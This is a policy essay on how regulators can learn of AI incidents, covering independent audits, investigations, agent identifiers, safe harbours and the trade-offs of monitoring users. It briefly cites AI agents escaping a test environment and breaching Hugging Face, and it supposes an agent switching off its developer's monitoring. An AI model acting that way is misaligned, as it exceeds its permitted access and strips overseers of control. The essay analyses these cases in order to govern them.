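Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution standard. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest people. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of a severe penalty.

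Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from breaking the link between plant and auditor and how much from the repeat measurements. An AI regulator would be wise to copy both. It could assign auditors from an approved list, pay them from a fee charged to developers, and have a second team search a random sample of the same agent transcripts.

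AI audits would still be harder than Gujarat's. An auditor of AI agents needs the developer to hand over complete records, whereas an engineer can measure a chimney's emissions without the owner's help. Developers could also object, with some reason, to a randomly chosen firm reading their most valuable secrets. Few firms have the skills to do these audits, and an annual audit may find an incident months too late to limit the damage.

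### Independent investigators

Audits look for problems routinely, while an investigation starts from a known incident. GovAI recommends that the law require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. METR had to accept OpenAI's choice of dates and questions, which an investigator with legal powers would not have to do.

Arnold and Llerena list questions that OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face breach left open, including how difficult the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had received and whether earlier incidents should have warned the company. They want governments to have investigative powers because officials can't specify in advance every detail they will need. The EU's AI Office has had such powers over general-purpose models since August 2026, but WSGR Data Advisor (2026) reports that the Office prefers to start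 with a "technical compliance dialogue". A dialogue is cheaper and friendlier than a formal investigation, but a company that wants to hide something gets more time to do so.

Investigators also have to establish whose agent caused the harm, which Hugging Face could not do alone. GovAI therefore wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever runs it. For example, agents could present an identifier, like a vehicle's number plate, that the developer can match to an account or an internal test. Websites could refuse agents without one.

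If AI agents carried registered identifiers, a victim could report an incident directly to the developer or the regulator without waiting for those responsible to admit it. But somebody has to issue the identifiers and keep the register accurate, and an agent that escapes from a test may drop its identifier or steal another. Criminals running a downloaded model would have no reason to use one. Traceable agents also create a record of what their users do, which some users will dislike.

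### Making it safer to report

All the methods so far work against a company's wish to stay silent, but regulators can also try to weaken that wish. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, proposes a safe harbour from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests a deposit that developers would pay before joining and get back in stages if they took part in good faith. A company would then risk losing money by staying silent, but somebody would still have to judge whether a company with few reports had been careful or had hidden incidents.

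Safe harbours can also protect outsiders. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* supports them for third-party evaluators, who may otherwise fear legal trouble for testing a company's model without permission. A developer's silence about a flaw matters less if outside researchers can find it too.

Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if nobody could obtain the reports for use in court. The physicians were stating intentions, and earlier evidence from hospitals suggests that protection alone leaves many events unreported. Still, the survey shows that a regulator's promise of confidentiality may not be enough if a patient's lawyer can get the report.

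A promise of leniency is easier to believe when the agency that receives reports doesn't also enforce the rules, as NASA's role in American aviation shows. Regulators may also avoid asking for reports that would make their own work look bad, and an agency without enforcement duties has less reason to avoid them. But when the American railway regulator copied the aviation system, again with NASA collecting the reports, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought the scheme was ineffective. Wei and Heim see similar obstacles for AI, where companies guard technical information from competitors and there are almost no unions to help run a joint scheme.

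Sending reports to a separate recipient also has a drawback, because a regulator that never sees the names can't act against a developer that reports the same failure every month. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that governments may need one system for learning from failures and another for holding companies responsible.

Near misses suit the first system well. They cause no damage that requires compensation, and by one estimate in health care they happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events. At that ratio, a regulator that heard about only 5% of near misses would still receive 15 reports for each harmful event, though many would be trivial and someone would have to read them all.

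### What the main proposals would change

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body through which developers share information, published its own proposals in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face breach. The Forum agrees with the independent researchers that regulators need early warnings, but would leave more of them to companies' discretion.

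| Question | GovAI | Wei and Heim | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses | Mandatory reports | Usually voluntary, without punishment | Voluntary sharing |
| Serious incidents | Mandatory, including in training, evaluation and internal use | A quick mandatory report, with details later | Reports only for precisely defined events, with time for analysis |
| Protection | Trials of safe harbours | Clear liability rules, with confidentiality where reporters need it | Voluntary sharing should not trigger a duty to report |
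| After a report | Independent investigation of serious cases, and checks that the developer fixes the problem | Analysis and sharing of lessons | Officials with the capacity to respond |

The Forum, which represents companies that the rules would bind, wants the companies with a duty to report to help define what counts as an incident. Under its approach, an event like the Hugging Face breach could easily count as a warning that a developer may choose to share. The Forum reports that voluntary sharing among its members has led to concrete safety improvements, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of how members use the agreement unclear.

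The Forum's arguments may be sound despite its interest. It warns that a broad duty could bury serious reports under trivial ones, as happened when American banks over-reported suspicious transfers. Some companies would also stop telling competitors about weaknesses if doing so triggered a duty to tell the regulator.

OpenAI has moved somewhat closer to GovAI's position since the breach. But the monitoring duty it proposed to California would apply only to conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. That would cover the attack on Hugging Face. It would probably not cover an agent that switched off OpenAI's own monitoring and harmed nobody outside. (OpenAI separately wants stronger protection against models that get round internal controls.)

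### Two objections

A safe harbour may excuse negligence. A developer could test dangerous agents carelessly, report whatever went wrong and avoid the penalty each time. The link between broad audit immunity and higher pollution in American states supports this worry.

Defenders can reply that a safe harbour need not cover everything, as the EPA's audit policy excludes serious harm and repeated violations. GovAI would also require developers to plan how to fix failures, and officials would check that they carried out those plans. These limits answer most of the objection, but each exclusion gives developers a reason to stay silent about those incidents. A regulator that excludes serious harm from its safe harbour therefore needs another way to learn of it, such as reports from victims or whistleblowers.

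The other objection is that sweeping disclosure rules can burden companies without producing much useful information. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes this argument in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). Thierer prefers a focus on critical incidents and warns that reports could lead to lawsuits. The burden can grow, as it has in American cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies run at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates.

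Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national database of AI incidents, would require reports only of events such as deaths and disrupted infrastructure, and would keep reporting of near misses voluntary. Jeanmarie also argues that reporting reduces the risk from lawsuits, because a company that learned from incidents can show a court that it acted reasonably. That may help a company that fixed the problem, but if the company did not fix it, the same report would prove that it knew about the problem.

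Arnold and Llerena propose a better way to limit paperwork. A developer would first send a simple notice about any of a wide range of events, and officials would request details only when they needed them. Arnold and Llerena object to California's definition because a developer often can't tell whether an agent's behaviour was deceptive or showed a higher catastrophic risk until someone has done the investigation that the report is supposed to start.

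There is also some evidence that reporting mandates help. A study that Wei and Heim cite found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there didn't report these breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw a 13.1% fall in complaints about data breaches. Both results suggest that companies became more careful, but they don't show how much regulators learned.

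### Watching users more closely

Regulators could also press developers to monitor users more closely, for example by keeping conversations longer or referring more users to the police. Developers would then detect more misuse among the users who stay, but others might switch to models that run on their own computers, where nobody monitors their use.

Suppose that a developer detects a share d of misuse, that closer monitoring would raise this to D, and that a share x of misusers would leave because of it. The developer would then detect (1 − x)D of the misuse, which is an improvement only if

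x < 1 − d/D

If monitoring raises detection from 40% to 60%, it is worthwhile on this measure as long as fewer than a third of misusers leave. If it raises detection from 80% to 90%, it is no longer worthwhile once more than 11% leave. A developer that already monitors well can therefore lose fewer misusers before tighter monitoring does more harm than good on this measure.

The total can also mislead, because people planning the worst things have the most reason to leave. Suppose that 10 of 100 misusers are planning serious violence, and that five of them leave along with five of the other 90. If detection among those who stay rises from 40% to 60%, the developer's published total rises from 40 misusers caught to 54, which looks like a success, but the number of dangerous ones caught falls from four to three.

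There is very little evidence on how many people would leave. The closest measurements come from the Snowden studies, in which the largest fall was 20% to 30%, in visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism. But those studies couldn't show how many people had gone elsewhere. If 30% of misusers left, a developer that had raised detection from 40% to 60% would find 42% of all misuse, losing almost the whole gain. If 5% left, it would find 57%.

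Evidence from workplaces is no more precise. Cyberhaven's figures on personal accounts show that employees can easily use AI where their employer can't see it, but not how many do so because of monitoring, since some may prefer the tool they use at home.

A developer can't tell from its own data whether a user has given up on fraud or moved to another model, because the account goes quiet either way. Reports from victims would help, since someone who loses money to a fraudulent letter can complain whichever model wrote it. If developers detected less fraud after tightening their monitoring while victims' complaints stayed level, the fraud would probably have moved to systems that nobody monitors.
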